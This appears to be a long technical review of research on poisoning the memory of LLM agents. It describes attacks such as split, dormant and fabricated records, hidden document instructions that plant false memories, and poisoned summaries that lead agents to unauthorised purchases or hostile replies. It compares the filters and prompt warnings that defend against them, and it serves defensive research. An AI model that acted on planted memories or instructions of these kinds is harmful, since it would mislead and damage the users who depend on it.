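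MINJA's attack rates may overstate the danger because they come from nearly empty memories. EHRAgent started with four harmless records and the other agents with none, whereas an agent in daily use has hundreds or thousands. The six-record experiment supports this objection, as does one of Dong and colleagues' own tests. On MIMIC-III, ASR fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of harmless questions rose from 25 to 100. But it stayed above 80% on eICU and above 95% on Webshop. Dong and colleagues suspect that MIMIC-III questions are so short and alike that harmless records about other patients compete with the poisoned ones. If so, the protection from having more harmless records depends on how similar an agent's tasks are.

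*MemoryDojo* reports a larger test in which the poison arrives in a tool's output instead of a user's question. After about 50 sessions of harmless conversation, four of the five memory systems still stored some form of the poison in more than 95% of runs, but it affected only 0% to 5.3% of later tasks, compared with 2.7% to 14.3% without the earlier conversations. The harmless records reduced retrieval of the poison but did almost nothing to prevent its storage.

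A low rate per task can still add up over long use. In Memora, the most affected of the five systems, the poison influenced 5.3% of later tasks but caused harm at least once in 45% of runs. The 45% figure matters more for an attacker who needs only one bank transfer. In Letta, another of the five, the poison had no effect on any later task.

Success also depends on the topic of the later question. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), attacks meant to change a model's answers succeeded from start to finish in 41.0% to 73.9% of cases when the later question was related to the planted memory, and in at most 1.0% when it was not. Attackers can also adapt when the memory already holds many records. In *MAFIA*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that MINJA weakened among thousands of harmless records and that a language model screening inputs flagged up to 83.3% of MINJA's entries. However, a newer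 query-only attack still succeeded up to 90.7% of the time.

The reply is therefore right about many of the headline ASR figures, but it is less reassuring about ISR, since a full memory does little to keep poisoned records out. It also gives developers a security reason to care about false positives. If harmless records protect an agent by outranking poisoned ones, a filter that rejects too many harmless records makes any poisoned record it misses more likely to reach the model.

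## Summaries: harmful content that stays below the filter's threshold

Agents that hold long conversations often save a running summary instead of the messages. A filter on the memory store can then check only the summary, which can be much milder than the conversation. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found that, with GPT-4o-mini, mild summaries of hostile exchanges still made later replies hostile, although a toxicity filter would have passed every summary. The same filter did far better when it cleaned the messages before the model summarised them.

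### The same conversation with and without a hostile agent

The experiment imitates a Reddit thread. Each run starts with a real post from a politics forum, and agents reply one after another in a chain four messages deep. The first agent has instructions to be either hostile or constructive, and the others have neutral instructions to behave like engaged users. The team ran each of 200 starting posts with both versions of the first agent and kept everything else the same, so any difference in the later replies should come from the first agent.

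Detoxify, an open-source classifier, scored every message and summary from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for toxic text. After each message, the model updated a summary of fewer than 80 words. Its prompt asked for the tone of the discussion as well as the key points, so the summaries kept some of the hostility. A summary limited to facts might pass on less of it.

The team varied what the later agents could read and used two main measures. The mean effect is the average toxicity of the other agents' replies in the hostile run, minus the same average in the neutral run. The second measure, the sub-threshold propagation gap (SPG), counts only replies that follow a summary the filter would accept:

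SPG(τ) = E[tox(v_{t+1}) | tox(M_t) < τ, hostile run] − E[tox(v_{t+1}) | tox(M_t) < τ, neutral run].

Here τ is the threshold, M_t is the summary after message t, v_{t+1} is the next reply, and E is an average over all such pairs. If acceptable summaries had no influence and the agents read nothing else, SPG would be about zero.

| What the later agents read | Mean effect | SPG | Toxicity of the last reply |
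|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.268 | – | 0.143 |
| Previous message | 0.166 | – | 0.017 |
| Summary | 0.012 | 0.097 | 0.033 |
| Summary and previous message | 0.168 | 0.140 | 0.147 |

In the last set-up, summaries from the hostile runs scored 0.085 on average, and none reached 0.5. The SPG of 0.140 doesn't measure the summary's influence alone, because the agents also read the previous message, which could itself be hostile. The last column is better evidence of that influence. Agents that read only the previous message had almost stopped being hostile by the end of the chain, and their last reply had a toxicity of 0.017. Adding the summary raised this to 0.147, although it barely changed the mean effect.

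When agents read only the summary, most replies were harmless, but a few were openly hostile. One in twenty had a toxicity score of about 0.68 or higher. Those replies alone would bring the average toxicity to 0.034 or more, so the reported mean effect of 0.012 looks too low. The mean effect should also be close to the SPG, since the filter would have accepted every summary, but the two differ by a factor of eight and the paper doesn't explain why.

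A stricter threshold might help more than the paper suggests. Wang and colleagues report that at least 99% of summaries would pass even at a threshold of 0.03. But if the hostile runs' summaries averaged 0.085 and none reached 0.5, more than a tenth of them must have scored above 0.03, so the 99% figure can't be right. The paper doesn't test how many harmless summaries a filter at that threshold would reject in ordinary use.

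### Cleaning before or after the summary

The team then added filters, all using Detoxify with a threshold of 0.5.

| Filter | Mean effect | SPG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.168 | 0.140 |
| Rewrite toxic summaries | 0.024 | 0.086 |
| Gate updates to the summary | 0.041 | 0.103 |
| Redact toxic messages before summarising | 0.003 | 0.0004 |
| Rewrite toxic messages before summarising | 0.007 | 0.0006 |

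The mean effect alone overstates how well rewriting summaries works. Rewriting cut the mean effect by 86%, but SPG fell by much less and came close to zero only when the filter cleaned the messages first.

The likely reason is that summarising removes the words the classifier recognises. In the paper's examples, the original messages scored above 0.9 and their summaries below 0.5. An insult becomes a polite, accurate remark that the discussion has grown heated, from which the next agent can still infer that it is joining an argument. A filter can act on the insult itself only if it runs before the message is summarised. The model also writes each new summary from the old one, so a hostile framing introduced once can remain through many updates.

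Besides their position, these filters differ in what the next agent reads directly. Cleaning a message early changes that text, whereas rewriting the summary leaves the hostile message visible.

The results for the late filters are also hard to explain. The rewriter acts only on summaries above 0.5, and no summary exceeded that without a filter, so it should have had nothing to rewrite. Those runs may have hidden the previous message from the agents. The gating run's 95th percentile for toxicity matches that of the summary-only run to four decimal places, which would otherwise be an odd coincidence. If the message was hidden, the right baseline for SPG is 0.097, and the late filters changed very little. The gating result is also odd because, according to the appendix, gating keeps toxic messages out of the summary, so it should have worked about as well as early cleaning.

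The pattern didn't clearly repeat on Llama-3.1-8B, where SPG without a filter was 0.015, with a standard error of 0.008. Rewriting summaries lowered it to 0.003 and cleaning messages first lowered it to 0.005, a difference well within the margin of error. Cleaning messages first reduced the mean effect more, to 0.031, compared with 0.081 for rewriting summaries. But another filter, which replaced toxic messages before they reached the transcript or the summary, left SPG at 0.014.

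Filtering before summarising is still sensible, because the original text contains more for a classifier to recognise. Filtering at both points adds little overhead and gave the lowest SPG on Llama, 0.001. However, the evidence for the very large advantage of early cleaning comes from one model, and the figures are not entirely consistent.

### An illustration of how small effects add up

Suppose an assistant keeps a running summary of its dealings with a difficult customer, and a filter rejects any version that scores 0.5 or more for hostility. Each version is slightly more hostile than the last and makes a hostile reply slightly more likely.

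| Turn | Score of the summary | Filter's decision | Chance of a hostile reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | Keep | 4% |
| 2 | 0.12 | Keep | 8% |
| 3 | 0.15 | Keep | 13% |
| 4 | 0.19 | Keep | 19% |
| 5 | 0.22 | Keep | 26% |

If the turns are otherwise independent, the chance that the customer gets at least one hostile reply is

1 − 0.96 × 0.92 × 0.87 × 0.81 × 0.74 ≈ 54%.

With a neutral summary and a 1% chance at each turn, the chance over all five turns would be about 5%. The filter made five decisions, each correct by its own rule, and never came close to rejecting anything. A threshold of 0.1 would catch the second version, but it might also reject an accurate note that the customer was furious about a late parcel, which the assistant should remember.

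The real experiment was too short to show this kind of growth, but repeated hostility did have a larger effect. In a branching thread where agents could read the full transcript, the mean effect rose from 0.107 when the hostile agent posted once to 0.225 when it posted several times.

### MemForm: early filters and plausible fabrications

Early filtering works on insults because they are easy to recognise. Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *MemForm*, put filters in the same early position but gave them records that read like ordinary work notes. (This is not the Pan who led the DriftGuard paper.)

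MemForm is a benchmark of 1,016 cases, each with a clean and a poisoned version. In most of them, the agent reads a few records of past experiences and condenses them into a policy of at most 120 words. It then uses the policy to make a new decision, without seeing the original records.

In one case, a support agent must decide when to merge duplicate tickets. The genuine records support merging only when both tickets come from the same account and concern the same order. In the poisoned version, fabricated records describe successful merges where neither the account nor the order matched. An agent that learns from them may merge tickets from unrelated customers. Typically, three of the four records in such a case are fabricated.

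Pan and colleagues tested three filters that screen records before the agent condenses them:

- The keyword filter looks for patterns typical of overt injections and unconditional orders.
- The judge, GPT-5.4-nano, rates each record's trustworthiness, its fit with the task and any attempt to override instructions.
- The sanitiser applies similar patterns, then has the same model keep, reject or rewrite the record.

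The table shows results for fabricated observations. ASR here is the share of questions on which the agent chose the attacker's action, among the questions it had answered correctly both without memory and with the clean memory.

| Filter | ASR, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | ASR, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 19.1% |
| Keyword filter | 66.2% | 19.1% |
| Sanitiser | 66.2% | 19.1% |
| Judge | 65.3% | 20.4% |

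With DeepSeek, the keyword filter and the sanitiser acted on none of the fabricated records, and the judge acted on only 1.3% of the records in the poisoned histories. The choice of model made far more difference than the choice of filter.

These results don't measure how well the filters stop overt commands. The keyword filter flagged no records in the benchmark, so none of the attacks contained the kind of command it looks for. In Karunanidhi's tests, which are a better guide to this, a language-model judge caught far more direct injections than simple pattern matching did.

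Even when the attacker wrote the stored policy directly, the text looked harmless. One correct policy is to restart a failing service only if it is confirmed to have no live customers, and otherwise to undo the latest release. The poisoned version is to restart the service whenever it fails. The missing condition is the only sign of trouble. On DeepSeek, the judge lowered the success rate of such attacks from 31.7% to 30.7%.

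Some MemForm attacks use no false records. One changes only the order in which the agent processes a fixed set of genuine experiences, and it succeeded 56.8% of the time on DeepSeek. A filter that judges each record separately can't detect this attack because every record is true. Having the agent process the whole set at once, instead of updating its policy after each record, cut the attack's success rate to 0% on DeepSeek and 1.7% on Claude.

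MemForm gives the attacker a lot of control, and its success rates are weak evidence of how often such attacks would work in practice. The filters also had no outside source to confirm whether an event took place. Within those limits, the benchmark shows that filtering text before it is summarised helps only if the original text contains something the filter can recognise.

### From toxicity to false facts and actions

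The toxicity experiment showed that a low score is weak evidence that a summary is harmless, and the same should be true when the summary contains false facts. Early filtering probably doesn't help with false facts, because a plausible false statement looks as ordinary before summarising as it does afterwards. False facts can also cause harm without being summarised. In a version of MemForm that stored each experience separately, fabricated observations still succeeded 50.2% of the time.

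False facts, such as a wrong account number, are also harder to measure because no scale comparable to Detoxify's exists for them. Wang and colleagues could use Detoxify both to filter the text and to score the damage, though they say other classifiers and human judges should check the results.

Summarising can remove harmful or sensitive content too. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) found that reducing conversations to key facts made a planted secret much harder to extract, and that retrieving more records didn't recover it. A false claim about a supplier is more likely to stay in the summary than such a secret, because it looks like a key fact.

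*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on agents' actions. In its tests, agents summarised material from outside sources, then used the summaries in a later task. An attack succeeded if the agent took a high-risk action that the user hadn't authorised, such as a purchase. With Qwen2.5-14B writing the summaries, attacks succeeded in 28 of 30 invented cases, and a prompt filter applied to the summaries didn't stop any of them. Checking the source of each memory after summarising also failed, because the summaries had lost their source labels.

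Planted instructions may still be more like insults than false facts, because a filter can sometimes detect them in the original text. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues stored 3,680 web pages without summarising them. A prompt filter on those pages cut the attack success rate from 100% to 60.9% and blocked only 1.5% of legitimate actions. Even with the full pages, the filter missed most of the attacks. The two tests also used different attacks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of summarising.

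## Split and dormant records: a benchmark of 1,227 cases

Most records described so far contain the false claim or instruction themselves, even if a filter fails to recognise it. Others mislead an agent only in combination, or only when a particular question comes up later. MemPoison-Bench, by Gao and colleagues, compares how well defences handle such records and openly false ones.

### One false belief, planted in three ways

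Suppose an assistant has stored a true record that a village choir rehearses in the church hall on Tuesdays, and someone wants the assistant to send a singer to the school gym instead. The benchmark's three levels correspond to three ways to cause this mistake.

- **Open record (level 1):** "Rehearsals now take place in the school gym." A single record states the whole falsehood.
- **Split records (level 2):** "The church hall is closed for repairs this month" and "When the hall is closed, the choir rehearses in the gym." The assistant names the gym only if it reads both.
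- **Dormant record (level 3):** "In weeks with a concert, the choir rehearses in the gym." This changes nothing until the singer asks about a concert week.

Each case in the benchmark has true background information, one or more planted messages, and a later question with a right answer and the answer the attacker wants. Gao and colleagues ran every case twice, once with only the background in memory and once with the planted messages added. The corruption rate is the share of poisoned runs in which the agent's final answer matched the attacker's.

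The benchmark tested ten models, from small open ones to GPT-5. The planted messages came from the user, a tool or another agent. One type of memory stored whole messages, another stored separate facts, and a third stored messages alongside notes and a summary. For each question, the search returned the three records that shared the most words with it.

With no defence, the agents answered 94.4% of clean runs correctly and gave the attacker's answer in 62.6% of poisoned runs. This corruption rate was lowest for GPT-4o (54.7%) and highest for GPT-5 (66.9%). It was 56.6% when agents stored separate facts and 67.9% when they stored whole messages, because storing facts separately could break up a planted message. Rates for attacks through tools and other agents were only about three percentage points higher than for attacks through the user, although the paper calls tools and other agents the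 more critical attack surface.

The cases were hand-picked, so these figures don't show how often such attacks would work in practice. Reviewers rejected 1,007 of 2,575 candidates. Most of the rejected candidates were open records, which were often too easy to detect. The reviewers also repaired many split cases whose combined fragments had failed to mislead an agent.

The scoring program may also count too many answers as corrupted. It compares the words of each answer with those of the two expected answers. Gao and colleagues had two people label 800 answers. Where the two people agreed, the figures imply that the program had labelled 265 answers as the attacker's, while the people labelled only 193 that way. They judged most of the others ambiguous.

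### The argument from composition

Gao and colleagues argue that a write-time filter that judges each record only by its text must either admit attacks made of split records or reject useful records. If it accepts both sentences about the choir, the attack enters memory. If it rejects the sentence about repairs, it must also reject that sentence in a month when the hall really is closed, and the singer goes there anyway.

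The argument depends on each fragment also occurring in harmless use. This is plausible for the choir but doubtful for the paper's own example, in which three statements together redirect a team's software deployments. One statement gives the address of the attacker's server, and a filter with a list of the company's own domains could reject that statement without checking the other two.

Even when the premise holds, the filter may be able to stop the attack while rejecting few harmless records. It has to reject only one fragment, so it can reject the one that is rarest in harmless use. If one harmless record in 50 resembles the first fragment and one in 10,000 resembles the second, filtering out the second also rejects 0.01% of harmless records. The dilemma is serious only if the attacker can build the whole attack from common sentences.

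Splitting also gives an imperfect filter more chances to catch an attack. If the filter stops each fragment 20% of the time, independently of the others, all three fragments of an attack get through 51% of the time (0.8³), compared with 80% for a single record with the same odds of being stopped.

A filter that can read the existing memory could in principle detect a split record, because the other fragments are already in the store when the last one arrives. But checking every combination is difficult, since 1,000 records form 499,500 pairs and over 166 million triples.

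There are far fewer combinations of records to check at retrieval time. *MemSentry* (2026), a paper on a write-time defence, describes another defence, MEMSHIELD, that looks for coordinated patterns among retrieved records. However, *SMSR* (2026) proves that no retrieval-time filter can give a meaningful security guarantee against an attacker who adapts over several sessions unless the filter uses provenance, a record of where each memory came from. A filter without provenance could still stop many attacks.

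Fragments can also be harmful in combination when none of them is false. In one part of MemForm, the benchmark on how agents form memories, Pan and colleagues changed only which experiences an agent kept from a fixed pool of genuine ones, and this could still lead the agent to a bad decision.

### How the defences did at each level

The table gives corruption rates averaged over the ten models. Dormant records make up 621 of the 1,227 cases, open records 353 and split records 253, so the overall figure depends most on the dormant ones.

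| Defence | Clean accuracy | Open | Split | Dormant | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 62.6% |
| Consistency check | 93.7% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 20.1% |
| Language-model judge | 93.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 17.8% |
| PromptGuard, adapted | 93.3% | 12.6% | 30.4% | 35.1% | 27.7% |
| Perplexity alone | 61.3% | 50.5% | 45.2% | 68.8% | 58.6% |
| Perplexity, modified | 93.2% | 20.7% | 28.1% | 37.0% | 30.5% |
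| Novelty filter | 94.0% | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% | 43.4% |
| Retrieval by source reliability | 94.0% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 52.4% |
| Combined defence | 93.8% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 10.7% |

The consistency check compares a new record with trusted ones already in the store. It cut the corruption rate by 89% for open records, 56% for split records and 64% for dormant ones. *MemoryDojo* correctly summarises the benchmark as showing that write-time filters admit records that become harmful later, but the better filters also prevented more than half of the harm from such records.

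The judge cut the rate by roughly three quarters for both open and dormant records. It probably did as well on dormant records because some of them state their instruction openly. The paper's example is a standing order to copy an outside address on a month-end report, which a filter can flag without knowing when the next report is due. The record about concert weeks would be much harder to catch.

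The judge, a small open model called Qwen3-8B, also received the record's source and a summary of the existing memory. PromptGuard, the first version of Meta's small classifier, judges only the record's wording and did worse at every level. It still did much better than its successor did in Karunanidhi's tests, perhaps because Gao and colleagues used a low cut-off score of 0.25 and the older version defines an attack more broadly.

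Perplexity filtering alone made open records slightly more successful. It probably removed true records that had competed with the planted ones, which would also explain the fall in clean accuracy. Gao and colleagues chose the thresholds to keep 85% of harmless records in a separate sample, so the filter must have removed either far more than 15% of harmless records here or the ones that the questions needed. The modified version also measures how far a record departs from the existing memory in meaning and vocabulary. It restored clean accuracy and roughly halved the overall corruption rate.

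The novelty filter rejects records with many words or addresses that are new to the memory. Retrieval by source reliability accepts every record but ranks those from less trusted channels lower. Both did little against open records and much more against split ones, as expected if losing one fragment often breaks the attack. The combined defence uses both methods and the consistency check.

Many of the 1,227 cases are variants of the same scenarios. When Gao and colleagues weighted 373 families of related cases equally, the combined defence's overall rate was 9.1%, so a few frequent scenarios don't explain its result.

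### What the consistency check costs

The consistency check gives each new record x a risk score against each trusted record m:

r(x, m) = min(1, 0.45a + 0.35s + 0.20u).

Here, *a* measures word overlap between the two records, *s* registers a mismatch in a detail such as an email address or domain, and *u* registers words such as "replace" or "switch". The check rejects the record if its highest score is above 0.58.

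Suppose the memory holds the choir secretary's email address, and a new record gives a different address as the current one. With a = 0.6 and both other terms at 1, the score is 0.27 + 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.82. The check therefore rejects the record, whether an attacker wrote it or the secretary really changed address.

A record with no mismatched address and no update word can score at most 0.45, so it always passes. If numbers don't count as mismatches, the check would accept a false number of playlists, as Aegis did. The false record about the gym would probably pass too, because even if "now" counted as an update word, the record would need a word-overlap score above 0.84 to be rejected. The check's success with open records suggests that many of them changed an address or a similar detail.

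The 93.7% clean accuracy is almost no guide to how many harmless updates the check rejects. In clean runs the memory contains only background records, which the check admits automatically so that it has something to compare later records with. The same applies to the novelty filter and the write-time part of the combined defence, so all three could reject every legitimate change of address and still score about 94%.

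A defence can achieve a low corruption rate by blocking legitimate updates along with corrupt ones. In a separate control, Gao and colleagues took a necessary fact out of the background and supplied it later as a legitimate update, then rejected every update. The corruption rate was 3.7%, lower than with any defence in the table, but the agents answered only 2.2% of the questions correctly. The paper doesn't report this test for the consistency check or the combined defence, so we don't know to what extent the defence with the 10.7% corruption rate also blocks legitimate updates.

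### Removing records to find the cause

To find out which records caused an answer, Gao and colleagues removed the planted ones from the retrieved set and asked the same question again. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how closely it matched the attacker's. The influence of record i is

Δ_i = s(all records) − s(all records except i),

where s is that score. For two fragments, Δ_ij is the drop after removing both, and the interaction is

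Ω_ij = Δ_i + Δ_j − Δ_ij.

Suppose the answer scores 0.9 with both choir fragments present and 0.1 with neither. Its score with only one present depends on how the fragments work together.

| | Both needed | Separate effects | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without the repairs record | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Score without the gym record | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Sum of the two single influences | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
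| Influence of the pair | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Interaction Ω | 0.6 | 0 | −0.8 |

When the agent needs both fragments, removing either one stops the attack. Each therefore looks influential in this test, although neither would do much alone. Their individual influences overlap, so the sum exceeds the effect of removing both, which makes Ω positive.

In the benchmark, removing all the designated fragments lowered the score by 0.478 on average, and the interaction was 0.176. The two figures would be equal if one fragment were useless without the other in every case. The interaction was about a third of the joint effect, which suggests that many fragments did part of the harm by themselves, or that only some cases depended on the combination.

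For dormant records, the test compares influence in two contexts:

activation shift = Δ(trigger context) − Δ(normal context).

Dormant records had an average influence of 0.414 in the trigger context. The shift between contexts was 0.242, so they still had an average influence of 0.172 in ordinary contexts and were not fully dormant. Open records had an average influence of 0.266.

Removing the planted records corrected 89% to 96% of corrupted answers, depending on the level. Deleting them from the store and running the search again had a similar effect. This is good evidence that the planted records caused the harm. But the test relies on knowing which records were planted, so it can explain a failure but not prevent one. It also took about 11 days on four graphics processors, compared with 3 days to run the whole benchmark with every defence.

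### Where the poison stopped

Gao and colleagues also traced each planted record through the system. A filter could block it, the search could miss it, or the agent could read it without any effect on the answer. They counted the remaining records as still harmful. The figures are averages over the write-time defences, including the weak ones.

The filters blocked 40.2% of cases with open records, and 25.8% remained harmful. For dormant records, 47.2% remained harmful. Split records most often failed at the search, which missed at least one fragment in 38.6% of cases after the filter had admitted them all. When the search returned the full set, the attack was harmful 83.6% of the time.

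The number of records retrieved therefore matters more for split records than for other records. Corruption from split records rose steeply once the search returned two or more records.

The type of search also matters. The main experiments used small stores and ranked records by shared words, whereas many real systems use embeddings. In an extra test on Mem0 without a defence, the team compared embedding search with a hybrid of embeddings and keywords, using a store of 500 records of earlier history.

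| Model and search | Open | Split | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, hybrid | 29.8% | 37.8% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, embeddings | 11.0% | 11.9% | 29.8% |
| GPT-5, hybrid | 33.2% | 40.7% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5, embeddings | 11.8% | 8.1% | 32.3% |

Switching to embeddings reduced the harm from split records by more than two thirds and improved clean accuracy. For GPT-5, split records became less effective than open ones. The headline rate of 51.7% for split records therefore depends heavily on a small store and a word-matching search. Dormant records remained the most effective in every setting.

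### Memories that wait for the right topic

*Hidden in Memory*, by Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, studies dormant records that come from documents. A user asks an assistant about a web page, contract or code file that contains a hidden request to save a false memory about the user. The memory may be a preference for a brand or a rule for handling files. It takes effect when a later request involves the same topic, so it needs no explicit trigger.

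The team used 700 pairs of documents and false memories. In 500 pairs, the memory was meant to change what the assistant says, and in the other 200, what an agent does. The team tested six models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one set-up the model saved memories itself, and in the other a separate memory manager selected what to keep. The team then tested 400 of the memories in new sessions without the document. Half of the requests in these sessions were related to the memory.

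| Stage | Memories about what to say | Memories about what to do |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by the model itself | 64.2–99.8% | 6.5–97.0% |
| Saved by a separate manager | 13.6–86.4% | 5.5–82.5% |
| Retrieved for a related request | 90–95% | 94–98% |
| Retrieved for an unrelated request | 3–8% | 13–18% |
| Used for a related request, once in context | 42–85% | 60–89% |
| Used for an unrelated request, once in context | 0–6% | 6–17% |

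The ranges cover the six models. Claude saved least often in both columns, and it often told the user that the document contained a suspicious request. It resisted mostly by refusing to save, but when a false memory about what to do was already in its context, it followed that memory in 60% of related tasks.

The team also calculated end-to-end rates for five of the models. For related requests, memories about what to do succeeded in 60% to 66% of cases on four models and in 3% on Claude. For unrelated requests, the rate was at most 5%.

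Those rates come from a set-up in which a language model chose the memories to retrieve. Embedding search was much less selective with memories about what to do. It returned them for 98% to 99% of unrelated requests, even when it returned only five records from a store of 40 to 60. A search that always returns its top five records will often retrieve a dormant one if the store is small. With embedding search, the estimated end-to-end rate for unrelated requests rose to as much as 27.5%.

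The team also tried some of the attacks by hand on public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi saved it in 22 of 25. All of these attacks had already worked in the laboratory, so the results show that the products were vulnerable but can't be used to estimate how often a new attack would succeed.

### Telling the assistant what not to save

Pulipaka and colleagues tested four defences that work through the prompt. The first is a fixed warning not to follow instructions in a document to save memories. The second gives the same warning in wording that a search procedure improved over many trials. The third, marking, puts labels around the document and a reminder after it. The fourth combines marking with the fixed warning.

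The table shows how often the model saved a false memory about what to say. Where there are two figures, the first is for the original attack and the second for a version adapted to the defence.

| Defence | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.8% | 64.2% | 88.6% | 95.0% | 96.2% |
| Fixed warning | 96.8 / 93.2% | 94.6 / 90.4% | 21.0 / 6.6% | 0 / 0% | 86.6 / 98.8% | 89.4 / 96.6% |
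| Optimised warning | 0 / 2.6% | 1.2 / 15.2% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% | 6.2 / 64.6% | 0.4 / 25.2% |
| Marking | 69.6 / 84.0% | 4.6 / 4.8% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% | 4.8 / 3.2% | 78.8 / 67.4% |
| Marking and fixed warning | 16.0 / 26.4% | 1.8 / 2.6% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0.2% | 3.4 / 3.0% | 68.2 / 56.4% |

The fixed warning stopped every attack on Gemini and almost none on the GPT models. On Kimi, the optimised warning worked very well against the original attack but not against the adapted one, whereas marking remained effective. If a developer chose the best defence for each model, the adapted attack would still succeed 25.2% of the time on DeepSeek and at most 3% on the others. A more determined attacker might do better, because the adapted attack was weaker than the original in several cases and so was not the best possible one.

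To test whether the defenses interfere with legitimate requests, the team directly asked the models to remember something in 70 cases with no document present. They tested only the two warnings, since marking requires a document. The models called the memory tool in 99.9% of 840 trials, and what they saved matched the request in 95.1%. The team didn't run these cases without a warning, so it isn't clear whether the warnings caused any of the mismatches.

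This test probably misses the main drawback of the optimised warning, which tells the model to save something only when the user's own message explicitly asks for it. In the study of real ChatGPT histories by Dash, Das and colleagues, users had explicitly asked for only 4% of the saved memories. A model that obeyed the warning literally would stop saving nearly everything else, including a diet that a user mentions in passing.

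A filter on the document avoids that problem. Pulipaka and colleagues had open models look for injected instructions before the assistant read the text. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, flagged at least 99.9% of the documents that contained an injection and none of the harmless ones. It also located the start and end of the injected passage in at least 95.5% of cases, so the software could cut it out and keep the rest. But the injections came from only 20 templates, and the team didn't test the models against an attacker who adapts to them. The models also looked only for instructions, not for false statements.

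## Tracking behaviour across turns: seven defences compared on two attacks

A dormant record can pass a filter and still change what the agent does several turns later. Liu and colleagues treat this as a general weakness of record-level safeguards. Their defence, MIND, looks at what happens inside a language model when it reads a record. They compared it with six other defences, including all three lightweight filters, on the same attacks.

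The filters that need little compute did badly. But a language model that judged records one at a time kept one of the two attacks out of memory better than MIND did, so the comparison doesn't show that record-level checks fail in general.

### What MIND measures

Liu and colleagues start from two observations. The first is that an agent's attention to the user's original request fades as a task goes on, and fades faster when the agent reads poisoned memories. Some fading is inevitable, because attention weights add up to 1 and each turn adds text that takes a share of them. Attention could fade faster in poisoned runs just because their records are longer, and Liu and colleagues mention no check for length.

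The second observation concerns hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each token on the way to predicting the next one. The state at the last token reflects the text so far. When Liu and colleagues plotted these states in two dimensions, those from poisoned turns tended to drift away from the harmless ones. The separation can't be very clean, since the paper later describes the raw states of harmless and poisoned memories as highly entangled.

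MIND uses the second observation to screen each retrieved record:

1. A language model reads the user's request, and MIND saves the hidden state at the end.
2. The model reads the agent's work with one retrieved record added, and MIND saves the hidden state at the end of that record.
3. MIND joins the two states into a list of 8,192 numbers, and a small neural network compresses the list to 64.
4. A classifier labels the result harmless or poisoned, and the software withholds poisoned records from the agent.

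The compression follows a principle called the information bottleneck, which is to keep only the information that helps with the decision. Training aims to minimise

I(Z; X) − α · I(Z; Y),

where X is the pair of hidden states, Z the compressed version and Y the label. I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term favours discarding detail, the second favours keeping whatever predicts the label, and α sets the balance. If half the records were poisoned, the label would carry just one bit of information, so an ideal Z could drop nearly everything about the topic and the wording.

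Mutual information is too hard to compute here, so Liu and colleagues train the network on substitutes for it. One pulls the compressed state of a harmless record towards that of the user's request and pushes the state of a poisoned record away. The classifier then draws several flat boundaries through the compressed space, and a record passes only if it is on the safe side of all of them.

MIND tracks behaviour less than its description suggests. It still accepts or rejects one record at a time, and it decides as soon as a model has read the record, before the agent has acted on it. That model usually isn't the agent. Liu and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B as the reader for every agent, so MIND measures how one small model reacts to a record and relies on the agent reacting similarly. The reader also processes at most 2,048 tokens, which is too few for a long task.

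Most of the benefit seems to come from using hidden states at all. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 44.5% of retrievals contained poison with no defence, 30.4% with an ordinary classifier on the hidden states, and 26.2% with the full method. The bottleneck and the multiple boundaries account for only about a quarter of the improvement.

Liu and colleagues didn't test MIND without the earlier turns, so their results can't show how much those turns help. DriftGuard provides better evidence that earlier turns help. Pan and colleagues found that its predictor did worse without the history of the task, and worse still when that history was shuffled. On one benchmark, shuffling lowered the predictor's ranking score from 0.61 to 0.39.

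### The two attacks

The first attack, *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), plants a few records in an agent's memory so that only questions containing a certain trigger phrase retrieve them. The attacker needs permission to write to that memory. In the original tests, the poisoned records were retrieved 82% of the time and the whole attack succeeded 63% of the time, so the abstract's average success rate of "over 80%" apparently refers to retrieval.

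The second is MINJA, in which an ordinary user gets the agent to write the poisoned records itself.

Liu and colleagues used AgentPoison against an agent answering StrategyQA questions and MINJA against one answering MMLU questions. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V4, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

### The other six defences

The three filters in the comparison that need little compute are perplexity detection, the AV Filter and a classifier built on DistilBERT, a compact language model. The classifier also checks copies of each record with random tokens deleted, and rejects the record if any copy looks harmful.

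The language-model auditor labels each retrieved memory harmful or safe, and removes the offending text from any memory it labels harmful before the agent sees it. This takes at least one extra model call per retrieval, but the auditor still checks one record at a time, like the filters that use less compute.

The sequential monitor is a small language-model judge that reads the user's requests in order and looks for a malicious purpose that emerges over several of them. It does not read the agent's memory. Other researchers designed it to catch people who split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts.

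A-MemGuard compares what the agent would conclude from each memory. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, give the example of a memory that tells an agent to prioritise urgent-looking emails. This is reasonable advice until a phishing email arrives. The defence then works as follows:

1. For each retrieved memory, the model writes out how that memory bears on the request.
2. The model reduces each explanation to a chain of entities and relations, called a reasoning path.
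3. A language-model judge reads all the paths and writes a plan that reflects the most common or most coherent line of reasoning.
4. The judge compares each path with that plan, and the software drops any memory whose path disagrees.
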